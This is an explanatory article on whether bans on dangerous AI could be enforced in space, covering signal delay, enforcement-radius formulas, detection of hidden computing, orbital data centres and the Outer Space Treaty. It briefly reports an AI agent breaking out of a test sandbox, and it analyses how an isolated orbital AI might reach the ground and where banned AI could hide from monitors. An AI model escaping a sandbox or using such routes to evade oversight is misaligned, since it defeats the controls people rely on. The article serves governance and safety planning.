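# Space expansion, light-speed delay and the enforcement of limits on AI

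## What does it mean to enforce limits on AI, and why would distance matter?

AI restraint means any rule that forbids, limits or delays the building or use of dangerous AI systems. Companies and governments have proposed many such rules, written for developers on Earth. If people or machines settle other worlds, the rules would have to hold in places that a signal from Earth takes minutes, years or millennia to reach. The literature on whether they could hold there is small and mostly speculative.

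Suppose the nations of Earth have banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, and settlers accepted the ban before leaving for Mars. Years later, a group of them starts building it anyway.

To stop the group, an enforcer has to detect the project, decide what to do and then act. An inspector in the colony, a meter on its power supply or a satellite that picks up the computers' waste heat might reveal the project. Distance from Earth doesn't slow this local detection, but the news then takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Earth, depending on the planets' positions. Officials there can deliberate as fast as they would about a laboratory in California, but a question to Mars and its reply take 6 to 45 minutes to travel, so they have to exchange messages rather than hold a live conversation. If the colony's police obey Earth, an order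 reaches them within minutes. If they refuse or belong to the group, Earth has to send force, which takes months with present rockets.

The people, machines and powers that do this work make up an enforcement regime. Its response time is how long it takes from the start of the violation until an enforcer can act at the site, including signal, decision and travel time. Meanwhile the project advances towards its point of no return, after which nobody can stop it, perhaps because the new AI has copied itself onto machines across the planet. Enforcement succeeds only if an enforcer can act before then.

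If the same settlement were on a planet orbiting Proxima Centauri, the star nearest to the Sun, the inspector and the power meter would work as well as before, but their report would reach Earth 4.2 years after they sent it. Even if Earth answered the same day, the order would arrive when the project was at least eight and a half years old. No technology consistent with known physics can shorten this light-speed delay. The delay is the same whether the colony's inhabitants are humans, AIs or both, and "colony" here means any lasting settlement beyond Earth.

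| Distance | Signal, one way | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| To the far side of the Earth | 0.07 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Earth to Mars | about 3 to 22 minutes | about 6 to 45 minutes |
| Earth to Jupiter | about 33 to 54 minutes | about 1.1 to 1.8 hours |
| Earth to Neptune | a little over 4 hours | a little over 8 hours |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
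| Across the width of our galaxy | about 100,000 years | about 200,000 years |
| Earth to the Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 5 million years |

The signal delay from Earth to Proxima Centauri is roughly 9,000 times the delay to Neptune. Within the solar system, decisions usually take longer than signals, since a signal reaches Neptune in about four hours and most governments need longer than that to decide. For data centres in Earth orbit, the delay is negligible. Between neighbouring stars, a government that sends an order may have left office before the reply arrives. A message would take about twenty times as long to cross the galaxy as writing has existed.

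### The limits that people proposed in 2026

Such a ban is meant to prevent loss of control over AI, a worry that governments as well as researchers were voicing by late 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development. The Institute said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could come to build more capable AI with no human involved. Burnham read the passage aloud to a parliamentary committee, according to the transcript Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Institute also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns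 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

On the day of that hearing, 30 November 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies published proposals for restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes slowing the field down. Amodei considers a stop or a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to get ahead. He wants legislation that requires risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and some general pacing of the most advanced models. The speed limit would be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve its successors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training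 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has, on its own, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will try out a 14-day version of the waiting period.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of capability. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would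 happen to a company that exceeded it.

Burnham made the broadest demand, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and they should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and the technology should stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham hopes to turn these guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

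None of this amounts to a binding worldwide regime. Burnham's compact is an aim, Amodei's legislation is an outline, and OpenAI's limits have no numbers. The closest thing to an agreement among American companies is an accord that President Trump and six AI firms signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary promise of internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have even less in place between them. They agreed that month to hold a dialogue on superintelligence (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but within a week The Star ran the headline *Trump rejects calls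 to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

A rule that binds only some developers lasts only as long as the others are behind. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes this argument against Amodei in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long, and that an international deal is therefore probably necessary. The group also estimates from its model that the six-week training delay holds back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland is writing about the United States and China, but his argument also applies to a space colony with its own computers and government, which would be one more developer outside the rule.

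In a passage excerpted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls a six-week pause "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. OpenAI, by its own account as Constantin reports it, halted both training and tests of its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The people who learned of the problem, decided on the pause and carried it out all worked for the same company. If AI development near another star moved at anything like the pace of 2026, several generations of models would be developed and replaced before news of the first reached Earth.

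### Singletons and vulnerable worlds

The idea that some rules may have to hold everywhere predates these proposals, and much of its vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. The agency might even be a moral code that everyone has adopted and that its followers enforce on one another.

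All of these could solve coordination problems that independent powers cannot, such as arms races or a scramble to colonise space. But if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, and no neighbour remains to overtake it, intervene or take in refugees. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

The definition of a singleton depends partly on distance. Bostrom wrote that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not count as one if independent space colonies existed within reach. Most of the table falls between these two cases. Signals and spacecraft can cross from Proxima Centauri to Earth, so the two places can help or harm each other, but neither could govern the other from day to day.

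Fourteen years later, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gave the main reason for wanting an agency with such reach. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no ball can be put back once drawn. His example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He considers it lucky that real bombs need kilograms of fissile material, which is hard to produce.

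The hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, civilisation will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

- States cannot watch and intercept reliably enough, in real time, to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law.
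- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned of the downsides of relying too much on governance.

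Settling space would make all three features worse. An authority on Earth cannot police Mars in real time, let alone Proxima Centauri, so real-time policing would need enforcers who live there. Coordination gets slower, and each new society adds motives of its own. This is a reason for enforcement everywhere only if one society could hurt the others, which Bostrom, writing about one planet, could take for granted. He counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. A small colony that destroyed only itself would not come near that threshold.

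### What the field disagrees about

Writers disagree on three questions: whether anyone can stop a distant violation in time, whether it endangers people elsewhere, and whether settlement should wait until humanity has answers.

If the orders have to come from Earth, stopping a violation looks feasible on the Moon and hopeless in Andromeda. The dispute is over the distances in between, and over how much a regime could achieve by stationing enforcers in the colony from the start. Local enforcers would remove most of the delay, but the regime would then be trusting people or machines that it could correct from Earth only years later.

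Jordan Stone (2025) takes the gloomiest view of the danger to others. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone argues that a single colony among many could release something that destroys them all, possibly a hostile superintelligence. But space may instead be defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing or destroying it. In that case, a forbidden AI might ruin the colony that built it but spread no further. Failing to intervene would then do little harm to Earth, even if the colonists lost everything.

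Stone suspects that any rules strong enough to prevent such a disaster may have to be in place before the first ships leave for other stars. *Space governance*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly warns that if groups rush to settle space independently, a humanity-wide ban on a powerful weapons technology could become far harder to agree. A wave of self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from local material and send them onward, could also be difficult to reverse once launched. But 80,000 Hours is wary of relying on a long delay to settlement, which might need more agreement among states and companies than anyone can obtain.

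## How long would a distant colony have before anyone could stop it?

Suppose a colony at distance *d* starts a forbidden project. The news travels to Earth at the speed of light, *c*, and arrives after a time *d/c*. The authorities take a time *t* to decide. Their ships, at speed *v*, then need *d/v* to get there. The response time is the sum of the three:

*response time = d/c + t + d/v*

If ships travel at half the speed of light, each light-year of distance adds three years to the time a colony has, one for the news to arrive and two for the ships to get there. At a tenth of the speed of light, each light-year adds eleven years.

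Proxima Centauri is 4.24 light-years away, so news of a project at a colony there would take 4.24 years to reach Earth. If Earth responded instantly, ships travelling at half light speed would arrive 12.7 years after the project began, and ships at a tenth of light speed would arrive after about 47 years. No ship could arrive in less than 8.5 years, the time needed for the news to reach Earth and a radio order to return. Because of time dilation, the crew of a ship at half light speed would age only 7.3 years on the way, but the project would still have the full 8.5 years of the voyage to advance.

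No existing spacecraft comes close to such speeds. Voyager 1, at about 17 kilometres a second, would need more than 70,000 years to reach Proxima. But settlers would need ships that can get there to found a colony, so their speed is a fair guess at what enforcers could manage. The time needed to build and equip a fleet counts as part of *t*.

Now let *T* be the time from the start of the violation to its point of no return. Enforcement from home works only if the response time is no longer than *T*, which sets a limit on distance:

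*r = (T − t) / (1/c + 1/v)*

If *T* is one year, Earth decides instantly and its ships travel at half light speed, *r* is a third of a light-year. That is about 700 times the distance to Neptune, but Proxima, the nearest star to the Sun, is almost 13 times as far away as that. Six months of deliberation would halve the radius. If the decision takes as long as *T*, Earth can't stop the project at any distance. Time the project spends hidden has the same effect as time spent deciding.

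Responding to a colony in another galaxy would take millions of years. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that a system of observing and punishing wrongdoing over such distances is doomed to fail.

### Mars

The signal delay between Earth and Mars, at most 22 minutes, would hardly matter in stopping a forbidden project there, because travel takes far longer. NASA's Perseverance rover took 203 days to reach Mars in 2020 and 2021, some 13,000 times the longest signal delay. Even a week of cabinet debate on Earth would last more than 400 times as long as that delay. Writers on space government still often begin with the signal delay, and an essay in The Space Review treats the delay between an event and the response to it as the central problem of astropolitics.

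For Mars, *d/v* only roughly approximates the travel time. Spacecraft coast along curved paths around the Sun, and good launch windows open about every 26 months. If a project began just after one of these windows closed, a force using present rockets might arrive nearly three years later. If *T* were one year, the outcome would depend on when the project began relative to the launch window, and a group planning a violation could choose that date. If *T* were one month, present rockets would always arrive too late.

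Better engines could shorten the response time for Mars. A ship that averaged 100 kilometres a second would cover 225 million kilometres, a typical distance to Mars, in 26 days. The main obstacle there is engineering, but even a perfect engine could not reduce the response time for Proxima below 8.5 years.

### How fast a colony could build a forbidden AI

The length of *T* depends largely on what a colony already owns when it breaks the rule. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops by which AI could speed up its own development: writing better AI software, improving chip technology, and expanding chip production. Better software needs no new factory, so a colony with a large data centre and some capable models could start on it at once. A colony with no chips would first have to import them or build an industry to make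 them.

The most detailed forecasts of the software loop concern the leading AI company on Earth. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the progress from an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff, to superintelligence. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26 per cent chance that this takes less than a year and a 43 per cent chance that it takes less than three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy.

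Much of the uncertainty lies in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Once AI does all the research, it gets better at choosing experiments, but useful ideas also become harder to find. The second effect is stronger in the model's median case, where each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the one before if only research taste improved. In 38 per cent of the simulations, the doublings get faster instead. The model's developers say that many of its inputs are intuitive guesses, and one developer trusts it less on this question than on when the automated coder will arrive.

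The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made very fast outcomes less likely by including the time a company needs to retrain a model before it can use a new algorithm. One forecaster gives a 25 per cent chance that, because of unknown bottlenecks, the step from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything will take at least six months. The same forecaster thinks the step is quite unlikely to take more than five years, because chip research would be automated. All these figures are for developers who go as fast as is technically feasible.

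For a well-equipped colony, a *T* of one to a few years therefore seems a sensible central guess, though nobody has made a forecast specifically for a colony. Evidence from 2026 gives some reason to lean towards the short end. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI released for 13 of its models, giving the logarithm of each model's perplexity on text from the company's own codebase. This measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

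A colony might have far fewer chips than a company on Earth, but it wouldn't have to discover everything itself, and matching a known capability takes less computation every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, while earlier work estimated about threefold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, estimates that the training computation later models need to reach a level others have already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A colony with access to Earth's research would be catching up in the same way. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which a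 colony could receive by radio.

News from Proxima takes 4.2 years to arrive. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a project that needed 100,000 chips at the start of that period would need only about 1,000 by the end. With a sixfold yearly gain, it would need about 50. Nobody knows whether either rate could last that long, and small projects may not get the full benefit, because some algorithms help only in very large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects this to slow progress at AI companies only slightly, but it could have a larger effect on a colony with few chips.

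*T* is shortest for settlers who bring the forbidden system with them or receive its trained weights (the numbers that make up a model) by radio. If they already had enough chips to run it, they might reach the point of no return within days.

At the other extreme, a colony has to build its own industry. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself, using American records of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder found that the economy's output could double about once a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are counted. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. This figure fits Mars better because Mars has no known coal or oil. At these rates, a thousandfold expansion would take ten to twenty years.

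Binder's calculation starts from a complete industrial economy with mature supply chains and assumes AI that can do all human work. A young colony would have only some of the 402 industries, and one missing part can hold up much of its production. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that high-precision gear reducers alone currently limit the world's output of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. Until a colony could make such parts itself, it would depend on shipments, and *T* might be decades.

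The colony's industry could also grow substantially before enforcers arrived. News from Proxima would take 4.2 years to reach Earth, and a fleet sent in response at half light speed would arrive 12.7 years after the news was sent. In that time, an economy that doubled every two years would grow about 80-fold, and one that doubled every year would grow more than 6,000-fold. Earth would have chosen the size of its fleet using news that was 4.2 years old when it reached Earth. The point of no return might then come when the colony could defeat the fleet, even if its forbidden AI was still unfinished.

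The table gives the enforcement radius in light-years for three values of *T*, with an instant decision.

| *T* | Order by radio, if the colony obeys | Ships at half light speed | Ships at a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| One year | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| One century | 50 | 33 | 9 |

Even the smallest of these distances is about 16 times the distance to Neptune, so with ships this fast Earth could reach any planet in the solar system within a month of the violation. With a *T* of a year or less, no other star is within range, even of a radio order. A century would bring the few hundred nearest stars within reach of ships at half light speed, but only a handful of star systems within reach of ships at a tenth of light speed. A century is hard to reconcile with Binder's growth rates, though, unless a colony starts with very little and something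 keeps it that way. If ships reached only one per cent of light speed, a response would take more than 400 years to reach Proxima.

### What Earth could see

The calculation so far assumes that Earth learns of the project as soon as a light-speed signal could arrive. Inspectors on site might report it that quickly. Without them, Earth would have to detect the project from a distance.

Large-scale computing is hard to hide from a nearby satellite, because computers turn almost all their electricity into heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how researchers find the largest data centres on Earth by looking for cooling equipment in satellite images. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* explains how the researchers then count the cooling units and fans to estimate how much power a site uses, and use that figure to estimate how much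 computing it can do. Images from a satellite orbiting Mars could be used in the same way to estimate the computing capacity of a settlement below.

The method misses many data centres under 100 megawatts, according to 404 Media's article. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which drew on many kinds of public data, lists more than 500 AI supercomputers and estimates that these are 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Inspectors could find a much larger share. Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, would put auditors in chip factories and trace past sales through company records. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, its designers think they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The other 1.5 per cent would remain unaccounted for even though inspectors on Earth can visit sites in person.

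A single data centre would be practically invisible from another star. One that used a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would add about one part in a hundred million to the heat already given off by a planet that absorbs roughly as much starlight as Earth does. If the data centre were at Proxima, its heat would reach Earth as roughly one photon per square metre of telescope mirror every few days, mixed with the light of the planet and the star.

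Existing telescopes could detect a colony at Proxima that used 1 per cent of the star's output, because its waste heat would be bright enough in the infrared. But a colony that started with one gigawatt would have to double its energy use about 43 times to reach that level. Even if it doubled every year, which is as fast as Binder's estimate for a whole automated economy, this would take more than four decades. Observers near Earth could tell that an industrial civilisation had grown up around Proxima, but probably not that somebody there had started to train a forbidden model.

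Observers also couldn't tell from the heat what the computers were doing. A colony that relied on robots for its farms, mines and life support would have large data centres for lawful reasons, and it could do a forbidden training run in one of them. Forethought raises the same difficulty about enforcing contracts between galaxies. If one party promises to run a certain kind of simulated mind, the other can't easily check from space, because computers running something else would probably look much the same.

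Access to the system itself would help, but only partly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), evaluators at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. They found this while testing public models on Earth, which they could question as often as they liked.

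### Ways round the formula

The formula applies to enforcement from Earth, but an enforcement regime could station forces closer to the colony. A fleet one light-week away, with ships that travel at half light speed and authority to act without asking Earth, could respond in three weeks instead of 12.7 years. Enforcement inside the colony, by its own police or by AI monitors, would reduce the distance almost to zero.

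The regime could also try to lengthen *T* by limiting what a colony may own, such as chips, power supplies or chip factories. For ships travelling at half light speed to reach Proxima in time, these limits would have to keep a forbidden project more than 12.7 years from its point of no return. Somebody in the colony would also have to check that the settlers obeyed the limits.

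## Can limits on AI be enforced within the solar system?

Every computer now working beyond Earth was launched from Earth, so governments can still decide what anyone in space may own. The largest plan to put AI in space is SpaceX's Starmind, a system of up to one million satellites that would serve as data centres in orbits only a few hundred kilometres up. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses private use of radio, approved SpaceX's application on 25 November 2026.

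### Data centres in orbit

Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that the satellites would measure 70 to 75 metres and fly at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres. At those altitudes, light-speed delay is too short to affect enforcement.

SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch one satellite, until 2035 to launch a tenth of the total, until 2038 to launch half and until 2040 to launch the rest, according to Smith (2026) in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) notes that the authorization doesn't specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million satellites, and EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) adds that the FCC deferred its decision on part of the application.

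Very little data-centre hardware has flown in space. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a satellite the size of a small fridge (O'Callaghan 2026, *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*). It carried a single Nvidia H100, the first data-centre-grade chip to reach orbit. The company says it has since trained an AI model and run a version of Google's Gemini in space (Dina 2026, *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*). China launched the first twelve satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (NSDPI 2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, describes that project as part of a broader military and intelligence strategy.

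Companies plan to put far more computing in orbit. Starcloud has booked launches in 2027 for two satellites of 8 kilowatts each, and it has asked the FCC for permission to operate 88,000 satellites with a total of 20 gigawatts of computing, more than a million times the power of those two. All the data centres on Earth drew an average of about 47 gigawatts in 2024, by O'Callaghan's figure. SpaceX plans to launch its first Starmind satellite in late 2027 with a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a system of 72 linked processors, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026).

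Critics doubt that anything on the scale of Starmind will exist. The astrophysicist Adam Becker called the idea "a fantasy" in NPR's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026), mainly because of heat. In a vacuum, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat radiator at room temperature sheds at most about 900 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a satellite that used 200 kilowatts would need over 200 square metres of radiator as well as its solar panels. That is feasible for one satellite, but Becker objects to the cost and difficulty of launching so much material. He also warned that a chain of collisions could fill low orbit with debris.

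SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) presents radiative cooling and abundant sunlight as advantages of orbital data centres. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) identifies sunlight as the main economic argument for going into orbit, because solar panels in the right orbits receive stronger and steadier light than panels on the ground. Operators also avoid the permits that delay construction on Earth. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. NSDPI expects orbital data centres to remain more expensive than those on the ground in the near term. Rockets are also a constraint, and Dina points out that Starcloud has raised money for launches it can't yet book.

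Restraining AI could become harder even if the critics are mostly right. Starcloud's plan comes to about 230 kilowatts per satellite. If SpaceX launched only one per cent of its proposed million satellites at that power, they would use 2.3 gigawatts, more than twice as much as a very large data centre. The fleet would be better suited to running finished models than to training new ones, because training needs very fast connections between chips. But it could run many copies of a dangerous model.

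### Who has authority over a satellite

The main body of law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined. Four of its articles bear directly on enforcement:

- Article VI makes each state responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, which need the state's authorization and continuing supervision.
- Article VII makes a state that launches an object, or pays for its launch, liable for damage the object does to others.
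- Article VIII leaves jurisdiction and control over an object with the state that has registered it.
- Article XII opens stations and equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visits by other parties, on a basis of reciprocity and after reasonable notice.

If the United States banned a certain kind of AI, it could apply the ban to a Starmind satellite as it could to a data centre in Texas. Other countries would have no such power over the satellite. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty does not cover satellites in orbit, so Chinese inspectors would have a better legal claim to visit an American laboratory on Mars than to inspect an American satellite passing over Beijing. The treaty also has no rule about AI, so a state that supervised and approved a forbidden training run in orbit would not be breaking the treaty for that reason alone.

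In *The Cloud Above the Clouds*, Muhammad Rabeet Ali of the University of London examines the weaknesses of this system (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres*, 2026). Ali warns of "orbital regulatory arbitrage", in which a company chooses which law governs the data on its satellites by choosing where to register them. Many shipowners similarly register their ships in countries with light rules. Satellite operators have less choice, because only a launching state may register a space object. But a state that buys a launch also counts as a launching state, so a country with no rockets could become a haven for forbidden computing.

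Ali proposes that states should register only satellites with which they have a genuine link, and that treaties should settle whose law applies to data processed in orbit. Ali also proposes a compensation fund for more than physical damage. Current liability rules cover injury, death and property damage, and they suit a falling satellite much better than an AI that does harm through the internet.

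American law also has a gap, because the FCC's expertise and powers concern radio. Mondaq's *Bringing Order to Orbit* raises the question of how far the agency may regulate activities in space beyond communication. Congress has spent nearly a decade trying to pass a comprehensive law on commercial space activity. In the Starmind case, the FCC said that effects on the environment and astronomy lay outside its jurisdiction. According to Newsweek, SpaceX will have to report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed, how many communicated with Earth and how many it has retired. As described, these reports would not include what the satellites were computing, which an AI regulator would want to know.

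The FCC also does not license every operator. Smith cites a Secure World Foundation list of nine companies planning orbital data centres, only five of which are American. In *To ODC or not to ODC*, the foundation's analysts Christensen and Shi (2026) describe how these plans went from marginal to a key trend within half a year. Brookings' *Orbital data centers feasibility gap is a governance risk* (2026) warns about the gap between such plans and what is feasible. Regulators who dismiss the plans may have no rules ready if some succeed, while those who believe them may neglect data centres on the ground.

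### From the chip factory to the satellite

If the leading powers agreed on a ban and wanted to enforce it in orbit, they could act at five points between the making of a chip and its use in space.

Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and all their factories are on Earth. Plan A, the proposed US-Chinese agreement, would count chips at the factory, including any later sent to space. If smugglers got some of the few chips that auditors missed, they could hide them far more easily in a warehouse than on a satellite.

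Orbit causes more trouble for rules about where chips may be located. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in 2025 would require states to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in declared, monitored facilities. Starcloud-1, with one H100, would fall below that threshold. The first Starmind satellite would far exceed it, and inspectors could not visit it in person. Such a treaty would have to forbid these satellites or approve them before launch and monitor them remotely afterwards.

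Nobody can launch a satellite in secret, because early-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines and radar follows whatever reaches orbit. Orbital launch sites are few, and in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration already reviews payloads for risks to public safety and national security. Inspectors could open a satellite at the launch site, or inspect it earlier and seal it. The number of satellites would make this difficult. To meet the FCC's later deadlines, SpaceX would have to launch 400,000 satellites between November 2035 and November 2038, or about 365 a day. Inspectors could not take each one apart at the launch pad, so they would have to work in the satellite factory, approving a standard design and testing samples.

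A government that controlled the ground stations for Starmind satellites could cut the satellites off. They would receive commands by radio and pass data to one another by laser, partly through SpaceX's existing Starlink network. Cutting them off would be effective against a company that wanted to use or sell the results on Earth, but less so if another country offered its own stations. NSDPI reports that China is building tracking and command facilities with partners in Africa and South America, so one government could not block every link.

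Cutting the communication links would leave the computers running and could also prevent the authorities from switching them off. But an AI isolated in low orbit would be in a weak position, because it would have no mine, factory or spare parts, and its hardware would probably fail within several years. Its best option would be to contact someone on the ground with a suitable receiver.

Telescopes on the ground can measure a satellite's solar panels and radiators, which limit how much it can compute. The American Astronomical Society opposes Starmind because its satellites would be extremely bright in the night sky, but that brightness would also make them easy to watch. Amateurs with modest equipment already track spy satellites. Spacecraft can also approach one another for a closer look. In 2020, a Northrop Grumman servicing vehicle docked with a communications satellite and took over its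 steering.

None of this reveals what the software is doing. Forethought notes that data centres in orbit may be more secure against data theft, but their isolation would also keep out inspectors who came without the operator's consent. The best option for inspectors would be a tamper-resistant device, installed in the satellite before launch, that recorded how the chips were used and reported to the ground.

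**Disabling a satellite.** The state of registry can order the operator to shut a satellite down or steer it into the atmosphere. If the state refuses, other governments would have to use force against its property. Anti-satellite weapons exist, but they are badly suited to large constellations. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites at an altitude of about 865 kilometres, within the range where Starmind would fly, and produced more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris. Shooting down thousands of satellites could start the chain of collisions that Becker fears and make the orbits useless to everyone. Jamming or hacking satellites, or damaging their solar panels with lasers, would produce less debris, but a satellite that can no longer steer is a collision hazard.

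The early steps are cheaper and safer than the late ones, but they depend on the cooperation of the countries that make the chips and launch the rockets, above all the United States and China. Current policy favors competition instead. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed Starmind as a way to extend America's lead in superintelligence.

### The Moon, Mars and the asteroids

Farther out, enforcers lose the ability to reach a site quickly, but a settlement's dependence on Earth can partly replace it.

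| Place | Signal, one way | Journey with present spacecraft | What would have to come from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit | a few thousandths of a second | minutes to hours | Everything, including raw materials |
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | about three days | Chips, most machinery, much of the carbon and nitrogen |
| Mars | about 3 to 22 minutes | six to nine months, with a window every 26 months | Chips and most machinery |
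| Main asteroid belt | about 10 to 35 minutes | several years | Chips and most machinery |

The Moon is close enough for Earth to treat it much like a remote base in Antarctica. Inspectors could arrive within a week if a rocket were ready, and Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty gives them a legal basis to visit. A lunar settlement would also find it hard to become independent because the Moon has little carbon or nitrogen, which people and crops need in quantity.

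Mars has carbon and nitrogen in its atmosphere, as well as water ice and metals, but a settlement without a chip factory would have only the processors that Earth had sent. Force from Earth might take nearly three years to arrive, so controlling the supply of chips would be more practical. Stopping shipments after a violation would do little good, because the settlers would already have the chips they needed for the prohibited project. Earth would have to keep the settlement's total supply below a safe level from the start, and better algorithms would lower that level every year. Cutting off food or medicine would work faster, but it would punish a whole population for what a few people were doing.

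Asteroids offer the best places to hide banned AI. The main belt contains more than a million that are over a kilometre across. NASA's Dawn spacecraft, launched in 2007, took almost four years to reach Vesta, one of the largest. A one-gigawatt data centre in the belt would give off about as much heat as an ordinary asteroid two and a half kilometres wide receives from the Sun. A good infrared telescope could detect that much heat, but astronomers would have to notice that the object was too warm for its distance from the Sun. A complete catalogue of asteroids, which astronomers already want for other reasons, would therefore help to enforce a ban on AI.

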